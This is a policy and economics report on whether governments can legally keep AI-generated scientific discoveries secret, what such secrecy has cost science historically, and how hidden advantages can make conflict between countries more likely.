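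The order forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". This exclusion would probably cover a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. It wouldn't cover a fast method of factoring large numbers, which is also basic mathematics but is clearly related to national security because it would break RSA.

Officials can also classify a collection of public facts if the combination reveals something new and sensitive. AI systems are good at finding such combinations, so a government model given only published papers could still produce a classified result.

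A contractor or grant recipient who thinks a new finding needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. This process is manageable for an occasional finding but would be much harder for a batch as large as the 372 solutions OpenAI published in October.

Agencies could cope by relying on derivative classification, in which staff copy markings from existing documents or follow a guide that lists secret topics. Staff can do this without the authority to classify new information. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify information and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which the Knight First Amendment Institute found government-wide figures. With AI, a laboratory could have software mark every result on a listed topic as secret. This would be quick, but nobody would judge whether a particular result was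 worth hiding.

### The 1985 policy on fundamental research

Universities have a further protection in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

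The directive's main rule is that these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government is supposed to classify it. The aim was to stop agencies from putting vague limits on work they weren't willing to classify.

Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive was still in force, and the Defense Department told its staff to follow it in 2010. No later president appears to have revoked it. But it is a presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress, and any statute that restricts information overrides it.

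NSDD-189 should protect many of the university-led Genesis projects. It does little for an AI company that pays for its own work, because its classification rule applies to federally funded research.

### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. The Patent Office checks patent applications and, if an invention might be sensitive, sends the application to a defence or security agency. If the head of that agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and impose a secrecy order, according to a Federal Register (2025) notice.

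*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that a secrecy order bars the inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention from disclosing it. The order lasts for a year in peacetime, but the government can keep renewing it. Someone who breaks it can be fined or imprisoned and can lose the patent. Inventors can claim compensation, although a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real".

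The number of secrecy orders has been rising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders, and the NSA requested only two. The latest available count, from a video discussion called *Your patent sucks*, is 6,543 for fiscal 2025, including 18 new orders on private inventors.

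Most secrecy orders cover work by government employees or contractors. Nestor calculates that private inventors received about 15 a year between 2020 and 2024. These inventors have little warning, because the list of subjects that can trigger a review is itself classified. The most recent fully public version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators.

An AI company can usually avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. The director of the NSA acknowledged in 1979 that if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". A company couldn't patent a pure theorem anyway. American courts also require a human inventor, so there might be nobody eligible to patent a discovery that an AI made with little human help.

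Nestor argues that patent reforms in 2013 widened the gap by giving inventors more freedom to disclose an invention up to a year before applying for a patent. The Act is more likely to affect an AI-designed sensor or engine part, because a company would want to patent it before selling it.

### Export controls

The US government requires a licence to export certain technologies and, in many cases, to show technical information about them to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Even a research team within one company could therefore find it hard to discuss a controlled discovery if it includes foreign citizens. The restriction lasts as long as the technology stays on the control list.

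Yet the Commerce Department's rules, which cover most technology with both civilian and military uses, generally exempt published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Export controls are therefore better at stopping private sharing than at preventing publication. A company might need a licence to show an unpublished result to one foreign employee, but not to publish it.

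A government can also restrict the AI that makes the discoveries. In 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut the models down altogether to comply, according to the digital rights group EFF. By November, Anthropic had publicly released a newer Fable model. A ban like this can stop outsiders from using the same model to rediscover a result, though it doesn't keep existing results secret.

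The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that such controls threaten free speech. It bases this partly on its 1990s fight over the requirement that Daniel Bernstein get a government licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court agreed with Bernstein that software could be speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the case left no binding precedent. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the slogan "code is speech" settles little, because the government already regulates many activities that involve speech.

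### Contracts

A contract binds only the people who sign it, but it can cover information that the government has no power to classify. In a contract, an agency can require a company to get approval before releasing results, or specify that the government owns them. Employees who need security clearances must also sign secrecy agreements, which can last for life.

Courts enforce secrecy agreements strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the prepublication review he had agreed to. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but Snepp still had to give up his profits. If the NSA adopted its reported proposal to require clearances for some AI cryptography research, the agreements that come with a clearance might do more to keep researchers from publishing than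 the clearance rule itself.

The government can also pressure a company by threatening to take its business elsewhere. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told agencies and contractors to stop using its products. EFF says the government did this to punish Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous killing or spying on Americans. According to MINT Research (2026), Judge Rita Lin threw out the measures in August, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech.

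The same reasoning might protect a company that the government blacklisted for publishing a discovery. But agencies can still lawfully choose another supplier, so a company that depends on government work has good reason to cooperate.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to silence a private researcher who hasn't signed a secrecy agreement. Courts presume that an order blocking speech in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court accepted in 1931 that there were exceptions, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, though, it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified a ban.

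Nestor asks why courts would let the government suppress a private inventor's idea when they wouldn't let it suppress its own classified documents. This is a good argument against most secrecy orders on private research. The argument is weaker for a working attack on encryption, which is more like the sailing dates of troopships than a history of a war, because readers could use it to do harm the same day.

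The closest precedent is the *Progressive* case of 1979. Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. The Department of Energy sued under the Atomic Energy Act. It conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that nobody had put certain concepts together before. Judge Robert Warren reluctantly blocked publication.

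The injunction lasted about six months. A Wisconsin newspaper then printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The decision shows that an American judge may suppress a private person's synthesis of public facts, and many AI results can fairly be described the same way. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it relied on a statute that covers only nuclear information.

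Mark and Scher consider whether the government could classify AI research more generally. They think this would be sound policy but expect serious legal trouble. They argue that courts would treat such a scheme as a prior restraint and allow it only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law first. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the NSA's reported restrictions.

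Mark and Scher's paper is about research into building AI, rather than what AI discovers. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a model, as that person's own speech, but not the model as a speaker. A mathematician who publishes a proof written by a model would probably have this protection. Protection is less certain for a company that lets AI agents choose their own problems and post the answers automatically. Research at a company may also get weaker protection than research at a university.

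### A dangerous theorem at a private company

Suppose a company's AI finds a way to factor the numbers used in RSA encryption in minutes on an ordinary computer. The company paid for all the work, has no government contracts and wants to publish.

The Atomic Energy Act wouldn't apply unless the theorem showed, for example, how to compress plutonium more efficiently. The executive order wouldn't normally apply because the government neither owns nor controls the result. The company has no reason to seek a patent, and export rules probably wouldn't stop it from publishing the result openly.

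The government could offer to buy the result and then classify it. If the company showed the theorem to the NSA, the agency could classify its own analysis, but this probably would not give the government control over the company's original.

If the company refused to sell, the government could ask a court for an injunction. It would have a strong argument about harm but no statute like the one in the *Progressive* case, and several justices in the Pentagon Papers case thought it important that Congress hadn't authorised a ban. A judge might still block publication for a few weeks while both sides prepared their arguments. Keeping the order in place for the years it would take to replace RSA would be much harder to justify.

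For a theorem that only weakens encryption in principle, as Anthropic's lattice algorithm does, the government would probably lose.

Going to court could also tip off rivals, because even a sealed case might leak. And an American injunction wouldn't stop a laboratory in another country from publishing the same theorem.

The government must also learn of the discovery before the company publishes it. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, may help. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). But sharing is voluntary, and officials with access to a model don't learn from that access everything the company has already discovered with it.

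Under current law, whether a company's discovery outside the nuclear field stays secret depends mostly on the company's consent. That helps to explain why officials negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI over the encryption findings, and it means the arrangement could end if either company withdrew its consent.

### China and Britain

China's government has broader powers. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest, and lists science and technology among them. The definition doesn't require the state to own or pay for the information. Secrecy lasts up to 30 years for the highest level, 20 for the middle and 10 for the lowest, unless other rules set a different period.

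The 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect data that become state secrets only when combined, much like the American rule on collections of public facts. It adds a category of "work secrets" for official information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

Chinese regulations from 2015 allow officials to classify scientific results if a leak would reduce the country's competitiveness in science and technology. The US executive order on classified information forbids classifying anything to restrain competition. In China, the secrecy authorities, rather than an independent court, also settle disputes over what counts as a state secret. A Chinese company with a dangerous theorem would therefore have much less chance than an American one of publishing it against the government's wishes, although we can't tell from the law how often officials use these powers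 on AI results.

Britain's patent rules are closer to America's. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the patent office can block publication of an application if publishing it might harm national security or public safety. The government must review a national security order within nine months of the application's filing and at least once a year after that.

British inventors get better warning than Americans about which inventions might trigger a secrecy order. In 2008 the British patent office released an almost complete list of these technologies, ranging from amphibious equipment to protection against intense radiation. Nestor argues that this makes it hard to see why the United States blacked out nearly all of its own list in 2009. Because the two countries cooperate, an American applicant under the least restrictive type of secrecy order can also file in Britain.

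### Gaps in international AI rules

The main European laws on AI leave national security largely to each government. The European Union's 2024 AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act wouldn't cover an intelligence agency's codebreaking model, even if a private company ran it. If the company also sold the model for civilian use, the Act could apply to that use.

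The Act separately exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Some discovery systems could therefore be exempt without any claim of national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed that month. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also lets each country exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems that aren't yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

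Removing these exclusions would do little to limit hoarding. Both agreements deal with the risks of using AI, such as discrimination and unsafe products. Neither requires a government to publish or share what its AI discovers, so a state could comply fully with both and still keep every new proof and cipher attack secret.

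## What does secrecy cost science?

Economists have measured some of the costs of secrecy by studying patents that the US government hid and later released. While an invention was secret, inventors elsewhere produced about 30–40% fewer patents building on the same earlier work. Some firms stopped patenting in the field after the government hid their inventions. But secrecy seems to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended. Nobody has yet measured these costs for discoveries made by AI.

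### The wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. By the end of the Second World War the office had issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one patent application in 25. Examiners passed sensitive applications to military and research agencies. If any one agency asked for secrecy, the office imposed it, and inventors couldn't appeal. In some years, more than half of the patents filed in radar and cryptography were initially kept secret.

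The office then lifted nearly all the orders at once, on November 30, 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used this release as a natural experiment, since an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He found about three-quarters of the orders in government archives and left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret.

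Officials chose to hide the more important inventions, which later patents cited more than 1.5 times as often as a typical patent, so simply comparing secret and open patents would mislead. Gross therefore measured the difference between secret patents and open ones from the same field and year, and checked whether it changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He also examined 13,131 patents that officials had considered hiding but left open, which should show no damage if secrecy itself was the cause.

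### Firms that left the field

The table shows Gross's estimates of how secrecy changed a firm's chance of patenting in a given field after the war. Each figure compares a firm whose wartime applications in the field were all made secret with one for which almost none were, allowing for how often each had patented before the war.

| Type of firm | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
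| No wartime research contract | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| Fewer than 20 patents before the war | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |
| 20 or more patents before the war | −22 points* | −18 points* | −18 points* |
| Wartime research contractors | +12 points* | +9 points* | +3 points* |

*Could easily be chance.

The firms with the highest rates of secrecy account for most of the effect. Some stopped patenting for a time, especially small firms and those working in only one field. A firm with a government contract still had a customer for a secret invention, but a firm without one could only offer it to the government and hope for payment later.

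The estimates for small firms are less reliable than they appear, because the small firms that later received the most secrecy orders may already have been leaving their fields in the late 1930s. The estimated drop before the war is also 27 points, although it is so imprecise that it could be due to chance.

A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results secret. Gross thinks the firms actually did less research, because large firms would have been the most likely to switch from patents to trade secrets, and they reacted least. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the inventions that firms never tried to patent.

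### Missing inventions and missing products

Secrecy also affected people who had never received a secrecy order. Among firms without research contracts, later patents were less likely to cite a secret patent from 1940 than a similar open one. For patents filed in 1945, which were secret only briefly, the difference in citation rates was 13 percentage points more favourable to the secret patents than it was for the 1940 patents. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern.

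However, Gross found no clear effect of secrecy on whether later inventors cited a patent, either across all firms or among contractors alone. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers, and this sharing may have been enough to keep others working on it.

The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original. After that, the difference faded. Gross interprets this to mean that people eventually returned to the hidden ideas, but many of the follow-on inventions they might have made in the meantime never appeared.

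To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company, and its customers may have bought something similar elsewhere, so the public may have lost less than Du Pont did.

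Secrecy could even cause a firm to lose patent rights abroad. The Patent Office's order barred National Cash Register from pursuing an application in Britain, where the company risked losing its patent rights if it did not proceed.

### Did the wartime orders work?

Gross tested this by tracking new technical words from the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, these words were no more common in other patents or in books than new words from open patents. Their use then jumped and stayed high. In a summary of the study, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples.

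This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, but much weaker evidence of what foreign governments knew, because spies don't publish the designs they steal. Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before "fission" became a common word in American patents.

The total cost to the economy is also unclear. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. They might have grown faster without secrecy, but Gross had no comparable group of fields to test this against.

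### Secrecy orders since the 1980s

The wartime programme was unusually large, and the war disrupted research in many other ways. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) avoids some of these problems by studying more recent orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, which still governs American patents. It starts with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had hidden and later released.

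The researchers counted citations to the older, public patents on which the secret ones had built, because inventors can't cite a secret patent they don't know about. Suppose a public patent on a radio antenna leads to an improved antenna, which the government hides. Other inventors can still build on the original, but they can't learn from the improvement. If that knowledge matters, fewer new inventions should cite the original.

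They matched each of these older patents with others from the same field and year that had the same number of citations up to that point but had led to an open invention instead of a secret one. The main comparison covers 505 patents whose follow-up was secret for at least three years and 1,244 whose follow-up was open.

The patents with a secret follow-up received 1.35 fewer citations while the order was in force. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a fall of 41%, based on the average for both groups, 3.31. Using the open group's average, 3.72, gives 36%, and another statistical model, better suited to citation counts, gives 29%. The loss is large by all three measures, and it didn't reverse when the government lifted the order. When citations up to five years later are counted, the reported fall is 45%, or 33% in the alternative model.

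Citations from other organisations fell at least as much as those from defence contractors. If the drop had occurred because inventors in sensitive fields kept working but stopped applying for patents, or received secrecy orders of their own, it should have come mainly from defence contractors. The loss was largest among inventors more than 1,000 kilometres away, with no clear effect within 500 kilometres. Distant inventors may depend more on what gets published because they are less likely to hear about an idea through colleagues.

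As a check, de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at secrecy orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. At the time, the Patent Office published patents only when it granted them, typically about two years after filing, so a short order didn't hide anything that would otherwise have been public. The result supports the study's method, but governments can't use it to estimate how much six months of secrecy would harm science.

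A government that keeps a discovery secret also loses what outsiders would have added to it. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a study of corporate research, found that about 35% of company patents that cite the company's own papers also cite outside research that built on those papers. A company that publishes can therefore get useful ideas back. These citations don't prove that the company needed the outside research, but a government that hides a result can't get any such help.

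### When scientists lose contact with the best work

Patents mostly cover technology, but much of what AI systems now discover is basic science. For basic science, the closest large experiment is the First World War, which split the scientific world in two. Journals from the other side arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years.

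In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. They found that after World War I began, the share of citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers didn't fall in the same way, so most scientists probably didn't know about the new work, rather than knowing about it and refusing to cite it.

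The researchers then compared scientists who had relied on the other side's best work with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on foreign research, while American biologists had mostly used American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists cut off from foreign work also produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

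The war could have caused this in other ways, such as by drawing chemists into weapons work. But Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, and they found no sign that the scientists who relied on foreign work died in greater numbers. The result also didn't depend on differences in how the war affected each field on each side.

Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Governments have the most reason to hide their best discoveries, and keeping one important theorem secret might do more harm than hiding a hundred minor ones.

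Still, losing contact with half the scientific world is far worse than losing a few selected results, so we can't use the 30% figure to estimate the harm of hiding 20 theorems while publishing everything else.

### Laser guide stars

Astronomers experienced secret science directly in the 1980s. Moving air blurs the view from a telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by changing the shape of a mirror many times a second, but to measure the distortion, the telescope needs a bright star close to its target in the sky. Most objects astronomers want to study have no such star nearby.

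In 1982 William Happer, a physicist advising the US military, proposed making an artificial star. A laser would light a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres above the ground, and a telescope would use the glow as its reference. The military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and a way to keep laser beams focused through the atmosphere, so it classified the idea. Military researchers were soon testing laser guide stars in New Mexico.

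Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, independently had the same basic idea and published it in 1985. Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner of the University of Illinois then made an artificial star over Hawaii and reported it in 1987, repeating work the military had already done. The government released most of its research in 1991, after American astronomers had spent years developing the technique themselves.

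The idea was secret for only about three years. Astronomers went longer without the military's experience of making it work, including which lasers and mirrors to use. Even after the release, building a working system took a long time. The Keck Observatory in Hawaii, which has two of the world's largest telescopes, didn't begin regular observations with a laser guide star until 2004. Secrecy wasted money and effort, and probably delayed some discoveries, but it doesn't explain most of that wait.

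### Gamma-ray bursts

Classification probably wasn't the main cause of the delay in the discovery of gamma-ray bursts, which is often told as a similar story. On July 2, 1967, two Vela satellites monitoring for nuclear tests recorded a flash of gamma rays that didn't look like a bomb. We now know these flashes come from enormous explosions in distant galaxies.

Ray Klebesadel and his colleagues at Los Alamos didn't notice the 1967 event until 1969, while comparing old records, and they couldn't tell where it had come from. Newer Vela satellites had better clocks, so the team could compare when a burst reached each satellite, work out its rough direction, and rule out the Earth and the Sun as the source. They published in June 1973, after finding 16 bursts.

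Klebesadel said that the burst data had never been classified, and the timetable fits his account. The team took two years to notice the bursts in its data, then spent four years collecting better evidence. Secrecy may still have played some part, because few astronomers would see the records of a satellite built to detect nuclear tests. A NASA satellite had also recorded some of the bursts, and its scientists confirmed the discovery within months, so other astronomers would probably have found the bursts soon anyway.

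### The case for secret research

Secrecy may also help people make discoveries. The CIA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, have produced radical inventions while discouraging their staff from sharing information. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that such agencies succeed partly because of their secrecy. Secrecy lets researchers test a strange or controversial idea that a manager would refuse to approve, then ask for permission once they have evidence it works.

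In the model, a researcher and a manager want the same thing. Testing an idea carries a political penalty, k, because it might look wasteful or unethical. Using the finished invention carries another penalty, c. Whoever approves a step bears its full penalty, and the other person bears only a fraction of it, x, if things go wrong. Let p be the chance that a test gives results good enough to persuade the manager, and B the expected benefit if it does.

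In an open agency, the manager must approve the test as well as the finished invention, and will do so only if:

p × (B − c) > k

A researcher who tests the idea secretly pays for the test, but leaves the manager to take responsibility for using the invention. The researcher goes ahead if:

p × (B − xc) > k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.2, B is 10, c is 5, k is 1.5 and x is 0.2. For the manager, the left side is 0.2 × (10 − 5), or 1, which is less than 1.5, so the manager would not run the test. For the researcher, it is 0.2 × (10 − 1), or 1.8, which is more than 1.5, so the researcher runs the test in secret, and both of them may be glad that it happened.

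The manager may even choose not to find out about the test. A manager who knows about it must either approve it, which lowers their payoff by 1.5, or stop it and gain nothing. A manager who doesn't ask loses only 0.3 from the test and can expect to gain 1 from a possible success. Joseph and Poznansky show that managers in this position won't check on their staff even when checking is perfectly accurate and doesn't itself lower their payoff.

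CORONA, the first American spy satellite, is Joseph and Poznansky's most favourable example. In the 1950s the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval, and he kept the programme short of money. Officers then planned to cancel it publicly and restart it secretly through the CIA. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and American leaders became much keener on space. Joseph and Poznansky treat what happened after Sputnik as effectively a separate case. CORONA is good evidence that an open agency can block a valuable idea, but weaker evidence that secrecy rescued it.

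### When the argument for secrecy fails

The argument doesn't apply to ideas that an open agency would test anyway. It also fails if managers get nearly as much blame for what they didn't know as for what they approved. In the example above, the researcher has no reason to go ahead once x reaches 0.5.

Keeping the researcher honest is harder. Only the researcher sees the results of a secret test, and the manager will take most of the blame for a bad invention, so the researcher is tempted to exaggerate. In the example, the temptation disappears completely only if the researcher cares five times as much as the manager about the harm from using a bad invention. The researcher would also have to be less troubled than the manager by the test itself, or they wouldn't run it. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots", and an agency may struggle to find them.

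A government may also regret finding problems in its secret research. In 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, let the chemist Sidney Gottlieb run MKULTRA, a search for methods of mind control, with almost no supervision. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without telling them, including Frank Olson, an Army employee who died in a fall from a hotel window soon afterwards. The CIA investigated his death but not the rest of the programme. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful, and the agency later destroyed the files.

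The model counts the political damage to the people who run a test, which may be much smaller than the harm to its subjects. The public may also hear more about secret agencies' successes than their failures, so a list of famous inventions can't show how often this kind of secrecy succeeds.

Joseph and Poznansky's argument is for hiding early tests from superiors, not for hiding finished results from the world. They say that secrecy is most useful at the start and that even secretive agencies may benefit from sharing more widely later. The Pentagon task force wanted early research to be open and thought perhaps 90% of classified technical information could be released, but it was concerned with secrecy from outsiders. A government could accept both arguments by letting small teams test odd ideas privately and then publishing most of what they find.

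AI may also weaken the case for secret tests, because a manager has little reason to refuse when a model can try a mathematical problem quickly and cheaply. The case remains stronger for expensive experiments and for controversial work such as codebreaking, even when it is cheap.

There are other arguments for secrecy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge some research suggesting that companies invest more when the law protects their trade secrets. And the harm from publishing a working attack on encryption could easily exceed the value of any later research it inspired.

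### What is different about AI discoveries?

The patent studies cover inventions that people made and understood. AI creates some new ways for secrecy to harm science and may reduce other harms, but the evidence for this is mostly a few examples and reasoning from older cases.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Anyone could look for mistakes in the mathematics that OpenAI published in October, but a secret result gets only the checks its holder can arrange. A complete proof in Lean removes most of the risk of error in a theorem, provided the formal statement matches the intended one. But many of OpenAI's solutions came without a Lean proof, and Lean can't check physical predictions, such as whether a new alloy will crack.

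Outsiders can also help judge what a result is good for, as cryptographers did with Anthropic's lattice algorithm. A government that kept such an algorithm secret might spend heavily on an attack that could never work. Secret decisions have gone wrong this way before. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter by Arvin Quist, describes how the British navy chose an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912–13, partly because it kept the selection process secret. The choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland.

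Secrecy can limit how well people understand a result produced by AI. A mathematician who proves a theorem normally learns why it is true, but an AI agent can produce a proof that nobody has read. If the proof is secret, a small staff may use the result without learning much from it, and nobody else can simplify the proof, teach it or notice what else it explains. GCHQ overlooked digital signatures even though its own mathematicians had invented the method behind them, so an agency would probably miss more in a result that none of its staff had worked out.

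Because of secrecy, other groups will spend time and money on problems that someone has already solved. In mathematics, the wasted computing may be trivial, but experts' time checking and explaining the second proof is more expensive. Repeating an experiment can cost far more, as it did with laser guide stars. Some duplication is useful, though, because a second team may find an error or a better method.

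Secrecy leaves gaps in what later AI models learn, because developers train them largely on published work. If a government hides a result, outside models can't learn from it or from what people would have written about it. Hiding a refutation could be worse, because researchers and models would go on relying on a false assumption. Published results can quickly lead to others in different fields, as when OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was used in attacks on structured lattices. Those attacks also give governments a reason for secrecy, since they are a step towards breaking codes.

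It isn't clear whether AI will make the loss of follow-on work larger or smaller than in the patent studies. A strong model might work out a missing result in a few hours, in which case hiding it would do other researchers little harm. But if AI also speeds up the work that builds on each discovery, a short period of secrecy could do more damage. If researchers used to need three years to build on a new result and now need one month, a year of secrecy that once held up a third of one step could now hold up twelve steps.

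## When does hoarding discoveries make conflict more likely?

Hoarding is most dangerous when a government has a large advantage that its rival doesn't know about and that won't last. The rival may refuse concessions it would make if it knew about the advantage, and the government has a reason to act before it loses that advantage. The worst case would be a discovery that seemed to threaten a country's nuclear forces. But secrecy can also prevent conflict, and most of the evidence on both sides comes from mathematical models and the Cold War rather than from AI.

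### Bargaining with a hidden advantage

War destroys lives and resources, so two countries should both prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes can't find one. Part of his answer is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has good reason to hide or exaggerate them.

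Suppose countries A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If A has a 50% chance of winning, each side can expect 50 − 10, or 40, from a war. Any deal that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose A's AI has secretly found a way to blind B's air defences, which raises A's chance of winning to 80%. A can expect 70 from a war and won't accept less. B still thinks the odds are even and won't give up more than 60. They can't agree, although a deal that gave A 75 would leave both better off than a war.

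B may suspect that A is hiding something. B can offer 40, which A will accept only if it has no secret, or 70, which A will accept either way. Offering 40 leaves B with 60 if A has no secret, but leads to a war worth 10 to B if A has one. Offering 70 leaves B with 30 for certain. On average, B does better by offering 40 as long as it thinks the chance of a secret is below 60%. If B puts the chance at 20%, it will knowingly run a 20% risk of war. Above 60%, B offers 70 and there is no risk of war. In this example, a hoard is more likely to lead to war when the rival half believes it exists than when the rival is sure.

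A could tell B about the secret, but a country without one would make the same claim, so B has little reason to believe it. An explanation detailed enough to convince B might also help B fix its air defences.

Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at 50%, provided it attacked immediately. He had better information than the Russians, because Japanese spies had studied Russian forces in the region and few outsiders knew how much Japan's army had improved. As Fearon points out, the Russians wouldn't have believed Japan if it had told them how good its troops were, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled the surprise.

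Hidden strength doesn't make war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Fearon also describes a danger that doesn't depend on secrecy. A country that is losing ground may attack now because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. In his model, the declining country attacks if:

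δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising country's chance of winning a war this year, and p₂ is its chance from next year onwards. The declining country's cost of war is c, measured so that controlling everything in dispute for one year is worth 1. It values next year δ times as much as this year. If δ is 0.9, c is 2 and p₁ is 50%, the declining country attacks if it expects p₂ to reach 58%.

A government could expect a shift of that size just from watching a rival's AI improve, without knowing about any particular discovery. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the inability to make binding promises is a bigger danger than hidden information. If so, disclosing discoveries one at a time would do little to reassure a rival that expects many more.

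### Advantages that disappear when shown

Many AI discoveries would resemble what *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls clandestine capabilities, methods that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an opponent knows about them. A government can't easily use them to deter a rival. If it keeps them secret, the rival doesn't know there is anything to fear, and if it proves they exist, the rival can develop a defence.

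In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the tracking to the Soviets, who then made their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them.

Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when the rival may struggle to respond. For example, in 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The method of interception was useful but far from unique, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive.

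A government can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. This approach would be harder to use with a mathematical discovery, because a government that proved it could read a rival's messages would reveal which encryption system the rival needed to replace, even if it kept the method secret.

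Hiding a weapon completely can also keep its users from practising with it in realistic conditions. Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, that a weapon may perform badly without such practice. Leaders who have only been told that a secret attack works may be overconfident, which makes bargaining more likely to fail.

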